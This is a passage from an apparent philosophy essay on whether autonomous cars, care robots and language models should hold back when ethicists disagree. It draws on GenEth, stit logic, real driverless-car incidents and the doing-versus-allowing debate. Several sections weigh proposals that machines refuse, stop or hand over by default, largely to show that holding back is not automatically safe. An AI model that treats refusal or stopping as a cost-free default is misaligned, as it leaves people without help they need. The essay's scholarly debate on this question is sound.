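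Philosophers have a consensus on the trolley problem by the majority standard that the Andersons applied to their own test. There was no consensus by the strictest standard on 11 of the 28 dilemmas that the Andersons offered as evidence of agreement. The third row shows that the result also depends heavily on whether people who are undecided or reject the question are counted. Someone who wanted machines to divert trolleys could leave them out to make the majority larger, and someone who didn't could count them to make it smaller.

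The survey covered philosophers of every kind, but the bar refers to ethicists. The two groups may not differ much, at least on some questions. About 45 per cent of all respondents accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 49 per cent of those who specialise in normative ethics. A more serious limit is that the survey invited only philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and more than half of those who replied worked in the United States. A consensus among them might disappear if a wider range of philosophers were invited.

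How people are asked may matter too. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist* reports an earlier study in which the order of the cases, which included versions of the trolley problem, influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as those of other academics. If a vote is close to the threshold, a machine's permission to act could depend on which question came first.

The Andersons relied on ethicists for their expertise. Their 2014 rule would lose that justification if a poll of the public, like the Moral Machine experiment's online survey on crash dilemmas, could satisfy it.

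### Contested choices in ordinary driving

Ethicists can disagree about ordinary driving as well as crashes like the one at the bend, so the choice of threshold can affect a car's daily work. When the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford's automotive research centre, he expected their meetings to be about choosing between the lives of passengers and pedestrians. He recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that they instead spent the time discussing how a car should approach a crosswalk. Any car that goes faster than walking pace may hit a child who runs out at the last second. People will not put up with walking pace, so whoever sets the speed has to accept some risk to children in exchange for mobility.

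A human driver judges by feel how much to slow down, but a manufacturer has to specify it. One slightly hasty driver makes little difference overall, but Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that small differences in driving behaviour across a whole fleet will add up to a sizeable number of injuries and deaths.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet passes a billion crosswalks a year with one passenger in each car, and that slowing down a little more adds four seconds each time and saves two lives a year. The passengers lose about 127 years between them. If the two people saved have 40 years left each, an ethicist who adds up years will think the delay is not worth it. Another will say that no number of four-second delays can outweigh a death. Their disagreement is as deep as the one at the bend, and it arises on every trip through town. The law does not settle it,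 because a speed limit only sets a maximum.

Himmelreich argues against trying to avoid the question by training cars to copy human drivers, because people drive in ethically troubling ways. He cites research from Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A car that learned from those drivers would reproduce this disparity, and ethicists would presumably all condemn it.

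Cyclists raise similar questions. A car behind a cyclist on a narrow road can squeeze past, or it can wait until it can leave more room, delaying everyone behind it. A car's position within its lane also shifts risk from one person to another. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, a popular summary of research from Ingolstadt, discusses whether a car should drive closer to a lone cyclist to reduce the risk of hitting a car with four people in it. An ethicist who would swerve at the bend to save the greater number has a reason to say it should, while one who refuses to sacrifice a bystander may well object to putting the cyclist at extra risk for the others' sake.

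The transport researcher Noah Goodall gives a formula that makes the moral part of such choices visible. In Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the car compares the paths open to it by working out a total for each:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is a path the car could take, and each x is a possible outcome of taking it. P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome given the path, and s(x) is its severity. The software multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds the results, and the path with the lowest total is the safest. Goodall calls the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally, since it has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale.

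He wrote the formula for crashes, but it also applies to an uneventful drive, because every route past a cyclist has a small chance of causing harm. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, focuses on such cases of risk and uncertainty. He worries that the trolley problem could marginalise the whole field if the public came to see it as the only ethical problem driverless cars raise.

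The Andersons' method offers little help with risk. They leave another part of the system to supply probabilities, outside the ethical principle. So even if ethicists agreed on every case in GenEth, a manufacturer could not use that agreement to decide how to weigh a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone against a guaranteed four-second delay.

### A strict bar and a loose one

If the bar requires agreement on how much each consideration weighs, it forbids nearly everything a car does. Ethicists disagree about how much delay is justified to save a life, so the car may not drive at any speed. Goodall describes a similar result for a rule that a vehicle may never injure anyone or let anyone come to harm. Under that rule, the car might never shift into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk of hurting somebody.

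If a bare majority on the verdict is enough to let a machine act, the bar forbids very little. It would have allowed action in all 28 of GenEth's dilemmas, and it would let a machine divert the trolley.

A defender can take a middle position, on which the bar requires only that ethicists agree an action is permissible. Ethicists who disagree about the best speed past a crosswalk may still agree on a range of acceptable speeds. Almost everyone would accept passing a school at 20 kilometres an hour on a clear day and reject doing so at 80. The car can then drive at 20, even if some ethicists would have preferred 15 or 25. This version also fits the reasons for the bar better than requiring agreement on the single best action, since a manufacturer can justify a choice that nobody considers wrong.

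The bar then applies only when every available action is one that some substantial group of ethicists considers wrong. For cars, this limits it to rare emergencies like the bend. In the usual textbook version, a car must either kill a pedestrian or kill its passenger by driving into a wall. Himmelreich doubts that this can happen. If the car is slow enough to have a choice, the passenger will probably survive the wall, and if it is fast enough to kill the passenger, there is probably no time to choose. His argument doesn't rule out the bend, where everyone at risk is on foot. He also doesn't dismiss dilemmas for being rare, since they will occur over enough driving and the manufacturer has to program the car to do something.

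The narrow version of the bar would apply more often to a care robot, since such a robot routinely deals with patients who refuse food or ask for a husband who has died. The bar would also do less harm there, because a nurse is usually nearby to step in.

### Does the bar forbid itself?

Experts also disagree about the bar itself. Tolmeijer and colleagues reject it, Formosa and Ryan think disagreement is no reason to keep machines from making moral judgements, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a stricter rule. If disagreement makes a moral principle unfit to act on, the bar seems unfit to act on too.

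The defender's first answer is that the bar restricts only machines, so a parliament can adopt it even though the principle behind it is disputed. This removes the contradiction only when people apply the bar themselves, for example by refusing to license a vehicle. If a manufacturer writes the bar into a car's software, the car holds back because of a principle that ethicists dispute, which is what the bar was supposed to prevent.

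The defender could also point out that the opposite rule, that machines may act where ethicists disagree, is just as controversial. Some rule has to cover these cases, and if every candidate is disputed, it is unfair to hold this against only one of them. That seems right, so the objection does not refute the bar. But the bar's defenders cannot present their rule as the neutral one to follow until ethicists agree, because ethicists also disagree about whether to follow it. They have to defend it on its merits and account for its drawbacks.

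### Would a ban end the debate?

The Andersons' practice suggests that people can argue about autonomous machines without having working ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues' complaint that a ban would not stimulate discussion assumes the opposite. When the Andersons entered the case of the hay bale into GenEth, its scale for harm ran only from minus one to plus one. They decided that this was too coarse and extended it to two in each direction, which they could do without a car. Their five ethicists likewise disagreed about 11 dilemmas on paper, and could have discussed why before anyone built a robot.

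Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey provides a small example of such discussion. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each machine by the ethical theory it used, and discussed their disagreements between rounds. After several rounds they still could not agree about four of the 49 papers, and labelled them ambiguous. They were only deciding which theory a machine followed, which is presumably easier than deciding which theory it should follow.

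Himmelreich's surprise at the crosswalk gives the critics a better argument. Philosophers had written a great deal about whom a car should kill, but he learned from engineers that how it should slow down was the harder question. A philosopher working alone with imagined cases might not have thought to ask it. He learned this in laboratory meetings, however, so at most it shows that somebody has to be building the cars. A permanent ban would probably stop development too, since few companies would pay engineers to perfect a car they could never sell. A ban that lasts only until certain questions are answered would give companies a reason to help answer them.

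The answers may not come. Philosophers have been free to discuss the trolley problem for decades and still disagree. Bourget and Chalmers's surveys found that between 2009 and 2020, opinion in comparable philosophy departments swung 3.1 points towards not diverting the trolley. By their definition of a swing, the gap between the two sides shrank by about six points, so philosophers moved further from a consensus. Among people who took both surveys, swings were under two points on most questions. Bourget and Chalmers say it is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth at all.

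For some questions, then, the "at present" in the Andersons' rule could last indefinitely. Himmelreich concludes that deep moral disagreement calls for a political answer, meaning a compromise that people can live under while they go on disagreeing. A defender of the bar who would rather wait for ethicists to agree still has to say what driverless cars should do at the bend if any are on the road in the meantime.

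## Does a machine that holds back avoid making a moral choice?

People who want machines to wait until ethicists agree usually want them to hold back in the meantime. A machine can do that by stopping, as a lift door does when its sensor detects a hand, by refusing a request, or by handing over to a human. These are fallback actions. A machine can also leave a human in charge from the start, as a car's automated control does when it lets the driver carry on. This isn't strictly a fallback action, because the machine had no task to break off, but it also leaves the situation to somebody else.

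When a machine holds back, the harm depends on who is left to deal with the refusal and how much time they have. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe a refusal that did little harm. Allen had driven from Texas nearly to the Pacific before he tried to buy fuel with a particular credit card. The card company's computer flagged his account for suspicious activity, and an employee removed the flag after he phoned to explain. They then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. Both programs merely refuse, but a dying patient may not have the time Allen had to phone someone.

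Allen and colleagues also ask, but leave open, whether a machine should hand over to humans whenever every option it can find might harm someone, and whether such a machine would be autonomous enough. Someone who supports barring machines from acting under moral disagreement would presumably say that it should hand over, and might add that by doing so it avoids making a moral choice. Whether that is true depends on what counts as refraining, which logicians have defined exactly.

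### Refraining and merely not acting

Refraining from something evidently takes more than not doing it. *Session 9*, a set of Ruhr University Bochum course notes on the logic of action, gives the example of a student who can spend the afternoon studying or slacking. Either way she doesn't make it rain, but nobody would say that she refrains from making it rain, because she couldn't if she tried. If she slacks when studying would have got her through an exam, however, she does refrain from passing it.

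On the analysis that Horty and Belnap (1995) gave in *The Deliberative Stit*, what it takes is a choice. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that". At any moment several futures are open, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. The agent deliberately sees to it that something is the case if two conditions hold:

- It is the case in every future that the agent's choice leaves open.
- It is not the case in at least one other future that was open at that moment.

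Under the second condition, an agent does not count as seeing to something that would have happened anyway, such as rain that was already coming. To refrain from something is then to see to it that one does not see to that thing.

Take a simplified version of one of the Andersons' cases, in which a pedestrian is in front of a car and the driver has not braked. Suppose the car's automated control can take over or leave the driver alone, and that taking over is certain to stop the car in time. Three futures are open:

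| Future | Automated control | Driver | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes over | Has no say | Unhurt |
| B | Leaves the driver alone | Brakes at the last moment | Unhurt |
| C | Leaves the driver alone | Does not brake | Hit |

If the control takes over, only A remains possible, so the control sees to it that the pedestrian is unhurt. If it leaves the driver alone, B and C both remain possible, and her safety depends on the driver. The control has then refrained from seeing to it that she is unhurt. This is true in both B and C, because the control did the same thing in each and only the driver's reaction differed.

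Now suppose that the control's connection to the brakes is broken. Future A disappears, and the pedestrian's fate still depends on the driver. But the control no longer refrains from anything, because it could not have taken over. In symbols, where α is the agent, dstit stands for "deliberately sees to it that", ¬ means "not" and ◇ means "in some future that is open now":

[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: A]] ↔ (¬[α dstit: A] ∧ ◇[α dstit: A])

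An agent sees to it that it does not see to A exactly when it does not see to A but could have, even though only the first description presents refraining as something the agent brings about. If the control could take over and doesn't, then it fails to take over in every future its choice leaves open, and there was another future in which it did take over. Those are the two conditions for seeing to something, so the control sees to its own holding back. Conversely, if the control sees to its own holding back, there must have been an open future in which it did not hold back, so it could have taken over.

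The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* attributes the account in terms of ability to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, and adds that the two accounts are provably equivalent in some frameworks, including Horty's. The equivalence means that a machine that is able to do something either does it or refrains from it. The Bochum notes also prove that anyone who can see to something can refrain from it, and that anyone who can refrain from it can see to it. Engineers who give a car the power to take over therefore also give it the power to let the driver carry on, and they can avoid this only by not giving it the power to take over.

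A defender might object that a car has no choices to make. The analysis does not require intentions, which Belnap (1991) deliberately leaves out of an earlier version in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*. But it does require open futures, and the inputs of an ordinary program fix its response. Belnap counted a program running or a starter motor turning as action only in a wide, mechanical sense. If he was right, the car at the bend is not refraining from anything, because it can do only one thing, like the control with the broken connection.

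This moves the choice to someone else but doesn't remove it. In Belnap's earlier version, an agent sees to something now if one of the agent's past choices guarantees it and it might not have happened otherwise. Suppose an engineer decides in March that the car must brake and stay in its lane in situations like the bend, and the car meets one in October. She could have written a different program, so she has seen to it that the car stays in its lane, even if the car itself made no choice.

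The same point affects who the bar can apply to. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) examines, among others, the principle that an agent has an obligation only if it can refrain from fulfilling it. On that principle, a car that cannot swerve is not obeying a rule against swerving. If cars have no choices at all, the bar has to be a duty on the people who build and license them rather than on the cars.

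People can be responsible for what they leave undone. In *Negative Agency*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke holds that a person can be morally responsible for refraining from an act, such as reaching for a chocolate, or omitting one, such as turning out the lights on leaving, and for what results. An engineer who never considered the bend is more like the person who left the lights on, and she may still be to blame.

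Horty and Belnap's definition is much less help with how bad it is to hold back. In future C, the control has not seen to it that the car hits the pedestrian, because B was also open when it left the driver alone. If the driver had fainted, B would not have been open. Leaving him alone would then guarantee that the car hits her, while taking over would prevent it. By the definition, a control that left him alone would have seen to it that the car hits her, just as if it had taken the wheel and steered into her. Most people would say that it let her be hit. The definition cannot express that difference, because it depends only on what a choice guarantees, not on how the harm comes about. It does not follow that the two are equally bad, since Horty and Belnap were defining agency, not blame.

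### How GenEth scores "do not take control"

GenEth scores holding back on each duty just as it scores taking control, and two of the Andersons' six driving cases show what difference this makes. In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object in his own. In Case 6, a person is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. Anderson and Anderson think the machine should leave the driver alone in Case 1 and take over in Case 6. The differences in the table are the preferred option's scores minus the other option's.

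| Duty | Case 1: take control | Case 1: do not | Difference | Case 6: take control | Case 6: do not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collision | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect driver's autonomy | −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Keep to speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to persons | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

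In Case 1 the car avoids the object and leaves its lane whoever is steering, so the only difference is the driver's autonomy, which is a reason to leave him alone. In Case 6 his autonomy counts for as much, but leaving him alone also scores minus one on the duty to prevent harm, because there is a person in the road. The collision scores are zero, apparently because the Andersons count damage to vehicles under that duty and injury to people under the duty to prevent harm.

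The differences in Case 6 add up to zero, so a simple total would favor neither option. The Andersons argue more generally that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact, and the principle that GenEth learned from the six cases is a list of alternative conditions. Under one condition, an option is preferable if it is at least one point ahead on preventing imminent harm, whatever its other scores. Taking control meets this condition in Case 6. Under another, an option is preferable if it is no more than one point behind on any of four duties: staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm. In Case 1, leaving the driver alone meets this condition, but taking control does not because it is two points behind on autonomy.

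Holding back scores two points higher than acting on respect for autonomy in all six cases, but the Andersons prefer it in only two, Case 1 and the drive to the hospital. It has that lead because a person is driving, not because inaction is innocent, so it would lose the lead in a car with no driver.

A machine barred from acting under moral disagreement may still end up taking one of the disputed options. Suppose ethicists disagree about whether a car's automatic control should take over from a driver who keeps drifting out of his lane. Under the bar, the machine should not act on its own, which presumably means leaving the driver in control. But that is one of the two options the ethicists disagree about. The Andersons score it as a violation of the duty to stay in lane, and nothing in their method marks it as the safe choice.

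They apply the same thinking to trivial matters, writing that even choosing to stay fully awake rather than enter a sleep state has an ethical side, because it uses more energy and shortens the machine's life. In the 2021 interview that Anderson and colleagues published, Susan Anderson said that there are always better and worse actions when a machine deals with people, so it never has to work out whether it is facing an ethical question. When the interviewers asked whether a machine might alternate forever between two conflicting duties, Michael Anderson replied that if the duties were so closely matched, it could simply choose either when time ran out. He was not talking about disagreement between ethicists, but his answer implies that a machine still deliberating when time runs out has not escaped the problem.

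Someone who thinks a machine should be more reluctant to cause harm than to allow it could still use GenEth. None of the duties in the six cases distinguishes causing harm from allowing it, but the program accepts new duties. With an added duty not to cause harm, it might select leaving the driver alone more often. The program can compare holding back with acting, but the ethicists who supply the cases decide how much each should count.

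### Stopping

Engineers have had to decide what holding back means for real cars. The German ethics commission left its "safe condition" undefined, but SAE International, an engineering association, defines a similar "minimal risk condition" in J3016, its standard on the levels of driving automation. This is a stable, stopped state to which the driver or the system brings a car when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The car may stop in its lane or leave traffic first, depending on the circumstances. At the lower levels of automation, a person has to be ready to take over, while at the higher levels the car has to reach this state by itself.

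On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told the American road-safety regulator in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

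Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor crashes because a stopped car blocks traffic. San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about stationary driverless cars blocking its engines. But pulling over still involves driving, and in this case it caused further harm. Ethicists would have agreed that the car should stay where it was, but the software got the facts wrong. The crash is therefore not an example of a machine acting under moral disagreement. It does count against the idea that a machine can always fall back on something harmless, because the car could hold back either by staying put or by pulling over, and it needed to understand its situation to choose correctly.

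Staying put can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, leaving cars waiting in the road. Asking first was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but it added to the congestion when a whole fleet did it during a blackout. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

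### Handing over

Waymo's remote employees were at work and expecting questions, but a passenger in a driverless car may be reading or asleep. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that people took over in 2.7 seconds on average. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 37 metres in that time.

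Some drivers respond much more slowly than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take control of a simulated car at motorway speed, and the times ranged from about two seconds to about 26. The drivers faced no emergency, so the longest times probably overstate the delay in a crisis. But someone who has taken the wheel may not be driving well yet. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

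The United Nations' Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. When such a car asks its driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. But if a collision is imminent, the car must brake or take evasive action on its own. The regulation's drafters evidently did not regard a handover as a way to deal with an emergency.

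Handing control to the passenger at the bend might technically comply with the bar, because no machine has chosen between one death and two, but the car will hit somebody before the passenger can respond. Handing over works much better for the care robot, because a nurse has time to think.

### Refusal by language models

Even a language model, which can refuse almost any request, may do harm by holding back. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, for instance on helping anybody build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic frames these as limits on what Claude does, not as goals for it to promote, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. But the company adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects, and it treats excessive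 caution as a real risk because people may go without information or help they need. Even when Claude declines to help, Anthropic wants it to direct people to emergency services if a life is in danger.

A designer can write prohibitions that a machine never breaks by doing nothing. If the machine also has a duty to help, such as GenEth's duty to prevent imminent harm, doing nothing may violate that duty. A machine can therefore rely on holding back to avoid violations only if it has no duties to help. Even then, a moving car can break a prohibition on hitting people just by staying in its lane.

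### A fallback agreed in advance

A defender of the bar can concede all this and still want machines to hold back, as a fallback that people agreed on beforehand and that other road users can predict. If every driverless car brakes and stays in its lane when it cannot avoid hitting somebody, a woman on the pavement knows that none of them will steer at her to save others. The car does not have to weigh one life against two. This fits Susan Anderson's view that humans make the decision when they give the cars their rules.

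People who disagree about particular cases may also agree on a fallback. The ethicist who would swerve at the bend might still accept staying in the lane as the general rule, because a car that sometimes drives onto the pavement to save lives has to detect correctly where everyone is. The Cruise car misread even a crash it had just been in. She would be accepting the rule because the software is unreliable, so she might change her mind as it improved.

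Predictability also has drawbacks. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A more serious problem is that agreeing in advance on what a machine should do helps only if people foresee the situation in enough detail. Cruise had decided beforehand that its cars should pull over after a collision, which was a reasonable rule for the collisions its engineers had in mind.

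The defender has also given up the claim that a car avoids the moral question by braking in its lane. Under her proposal, people consider the options in advance and choose one, and they owe the families of the two people in the road an explanation. Their explanation may be a good one if failing to steer away from two people is less wrong than steering into one person. But they have to argue that it is less wrong, because that doesn't follow from the car's holding back.

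## Is letting harm happen less wrong than causing it?

A manufacturer whose car stays in its lane and kills the two people at the bend might tell their families that letting two people die is less wrong than killing one. This answer relies on the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent an equal harm. The doctrine implies only that a reason, such as the burden of saving someone, may justify letting her die without justifying killing her, so it does not excuse every omission.

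If the doctrine is wrong and there is no moral difference between doing and allowing harm, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians when this reduces the number of deaths in a war, and there should be an outcry about the millions of children we let die of malnutrition, dehydration and measles. Consequentialists deny the difference, and nearly all their opponents accept it. Anyone who defends the bar by appealing to the doctrine is therefore relying on a moral view that ethicists dispute.

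### Two men and a drowning child

The best-known case against the doctrine is *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975), which the philosopher James Rachels published in a medical journal. In 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but allowed patients and their families to stop extraordinary treatment once death was imminent. Rachels asked doctors to consider a man with throat cancer who will die within days, is in pain that nothing relieves, and begs for an end to it. Under the policy, his doctor may withhold treatment but may not give a lethal injection. Yet without the injection the man may take longer to die and suffer more, even though the reason for withholding treatment was to spare him pain.

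Rachels also objected that the policy made survival depend on irrelevant facts. Some babies with Down's syndrome have a blocked intestine, which surgeons can clear without great difficulty. Some parents and doctors refused the operation because of the syndrome, and the babies died of dehydration and infection over hours or days. Babies with the syndrome but a healthy intestine lived, because there was no operation to refuse.

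To test whether killing is worse in itself than letting die, Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in his bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him back under if necessary. If killing were worse in itself, Jones could say in his defence that he only let the boy die. Rachels called such a defence a "grotesque perversion of moral reasoning". He concluded that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons.

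He thought people believe otherwise because the killings they hear about are mostly murders, while the cases of letting someone die mostly involve doctors acting out of kindness. Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful omission less severely than an equally harmful act, may also play a part.

Rachels argued that a doctor who withholds treatment does something, because he lets the patient die. He does this by not giving medicine, just as he can insult someone by not shaking his hand. This point is enough to support Tolmeijer and colleagues' claim that a decision not to act has a moral dimension. Their claim is much weaker than the claim that killing and letting die are equally wrong, and someone who thinks killing is worse can accept it.

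### Does the bathtub case generalise?

Some critics doubt that Rachels's two cases match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Scott Hill, who notes that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith could not, because his cousin was in no danger until Smith attacked him. Hill adds a third man who finds the boy already drowning and decides to kill him anyway. This man seems to behave worse than either Smith or Jones, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life.

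Shelly Kagan's objection applies even if Smith and Jones are equally bad. Rachels generalizes from one pair of cases to all cases of killing and letting die, which assumes that if a factor matters in any case, it must make a difference in every case where all else is equal. Kagan traces this assumption to the idea that the morality of an act is a sum, to which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. But factors might combine in another way, such as by multiplying, in which case changing one makes no difference when another is zero.

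Another pair of cases points the other way. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, describes them as follows:

- A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He drives on, and the boulder kills Victor.
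- A boulder is blocking Bob's only road to the hospital. He pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

Most people think that Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder, although in both cases Victor dies and Bob would die if he did anything else. If Rachels may generalise from the bathtub case and conclude that killing is no worse than letting die, his opponents may generalise from the boulder case and conclude that it is worse. These conclusions contradict each other. Kagan attacks the doctrine elsewhere, and his point here is only that Rachels's cases cannot refute it.

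Warren Quinn explains why the two men in the bathroom seem equally bad even if the doctrine is true. In his view, the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. He compares the right to keep people out of one's home. The police need less justification to override that right than an ordinary citizen does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse. Similarly, a good reason might justify letting a child drown when it would not justify drowning him. Smith and Jones had no good reason, so this difference did not affect their cases.

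This matters for machines because nobody designing a car's software has Jones's motives. The people who write its rules are looking for a justification for one death or another, and Quinn thinks the distinction between causing harm and letting it happen makes a moral difference in such cases.

### Why causing harm might be worse

Philippa Foot connected the doctrine with negative rights, which are rights against interference, and positive rights, which are rights to others' help. Negative rights are usually stronger, in that it takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding goods or services from her.

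Foot determined which harms are interference by looking at the sequence of events that ends in the harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm, whereas someone who fails to stop it, or removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, merely allows harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this distinction differs from the one between moving and staying still. For example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the play rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it.

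Foot used her account to explain two cases. A judge may not frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot in which five people would die, yet a trolley driver may steer away from five people on the track and run over one. The judge must choose between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver must choose between killing one and killing five. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's explanation does not cover her, yet most people still think she may divert the trolley. Thomson later changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not divert it, because someone who would not turn the trolley on herself should not turn it on a stranger.

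Quinn gave a deeper reason for ranking negative rights higher. If others were allowed to injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your wishes about your own body would carry no special authority. Your body would then seem, Quinn wrote, "to belong to the human community". For it to be yours, your wishes about it must sometimes prevail over the greater needs of others.

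Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn's argument shows at most that people need some rights that resist being overridden for the greater good, but not why those should be rights against being harmed. For example, the argument doesn't rule out giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body instead.

Woollard tries to close this gap. She argues that a person does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and merely allows it if that fact is a background condition. Bob's pushing the boulder is part of the sequence that kills Victor, while the absence of Bob's car from the boulder's path is a background condition, like the absence of a wall.

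Whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm also depends on who owns it. If Bob's car happens to be parked in the boulder's path and he drives it away to get to the hospital, he merely stops protecting Victor. If the car is Victor's, Woollard says Bob does harm, because he takes away a protection Victor already had.

She then distinguishes two ways in which one person can intrude on another. Bob intrudes on Victor by pushing the boulder, because his behaviour damages Victor's body. If morality required Bob to block the boulder with his car, Victor's needs would intrude on Bob, because Bob would have to put his belongings, and here his life, at Victor's disposal. Woollard argues that something really belongs to a person only if he has some protection against both kinds of intrusion. My car is hardly mine if anybody may take it apart when he needs to, or if I must drive strangers around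 whenever that would do more good than my own errand. The doctrine provides both protections, since it forbids people to do harm even when refraining requires a considerable sacrifice, and permits them to allow harm when preventing it would require one.

This answers Howard-Snyder better than Quinn did, because it ties the priority of these rights to what owning something involves. The protection is strong but not absolute. Woollard says that her car would still be hers if she had to use it to drive a heart-attack victim to hospital. A review of her later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, objects that her account seems unable to recognise some clear cases of doing harm. A consequentialist can also reply that people's bodies belong to them only in a weaker sense that gives no such protection. Woollard finds that highly implausible, and the dispute about the doctrine probably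 depends on whether one agrees with her.

The manufacturer's answer to the families fails even if Woollard is right. The car at the bend is like Foot's trolley driver, not a bystander. It is already heading for the two people and will run them over if it stays in its lane, so it has to choose between killing one and killing two. The ethicist who would not steer onto the pavement may still be right, but she needs a different reason, such as that the person on the pavement has no part in the danger. The doctrine is more useful for a machine that is not already part of the danger, like a care robot that sees a patient fall into a pond.

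### A machine's own omissions

A human bystander who does not go in after the patient could say that she did not push him in and that rescuing him would have demanded too much of her. At most the first excuse applies to a robot. The second half of Woollard's defence, the permission to allow harm, exists to protect the agent, so it does not cover a robot, which has no trip to the hospital to make and, as far as anyone knows, no life that a duty to rescue would disrupt.

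A machine's help may harm other people. For example, a car that swerves into a tree to protect a pedestrian damages its owner's property and may injure its passenger. The permission not to help would then belong to the owner or the passenger, and it would be much weaker when helping did them almost no harm.

The other half of the defence, which protects the victim, is easier to apply to machines. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that a pedestrian's body belongs to her even when no human is at the wheel, so she still needs protection from anyone or anything that drives into her. Kamm likewise holds that a machine can violate a person's moral status, though she adds that defences based on the agent's point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. One such defence is Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who hold themselves responsible must attach special importance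 to what they do. It's hard to see how that argument would apply to a program that does not hold itself responsible for anything.

So the doctrine gives a machine a strong reason not to injure people but little excuse for failing to help them when it can do so safely. This is very different from a general rule that the machine should not act when ethicists disagree.

A machine that holds back can also stop others from helping. A driverless car that stops in the road and blocks a fire engine has not started the fire, but it keeps the people in the house from being rescued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Matthew Hanser's view that preventing people from being saved is neither doing nor allowing harm. He considers it morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if what the victims need does not belong to the person who gets in the way. The example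 meets that condition, since the fire engine does not belong to the car's owner.

One might go further and deny that the doctrine applies to machines at all. Woollard discusses an argument by Talbot and two colleagues that autonomous machines are more like earthquakes than people, because they have no conscious beliefs or desires and so do not act for reasons and cannot have duties. Only the outcomes they produce can be good or bad, and the best world would be one in which they maximised good outcomes. On this view, the car at the bend should hit one person instead of two. But Talbot and his colleagues do not conclude that people should build such a car. They find it hard to see how designing and releasing a machine that will kill Agatha is less wrong for a programmer than killing her himself.

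### The designer's omission

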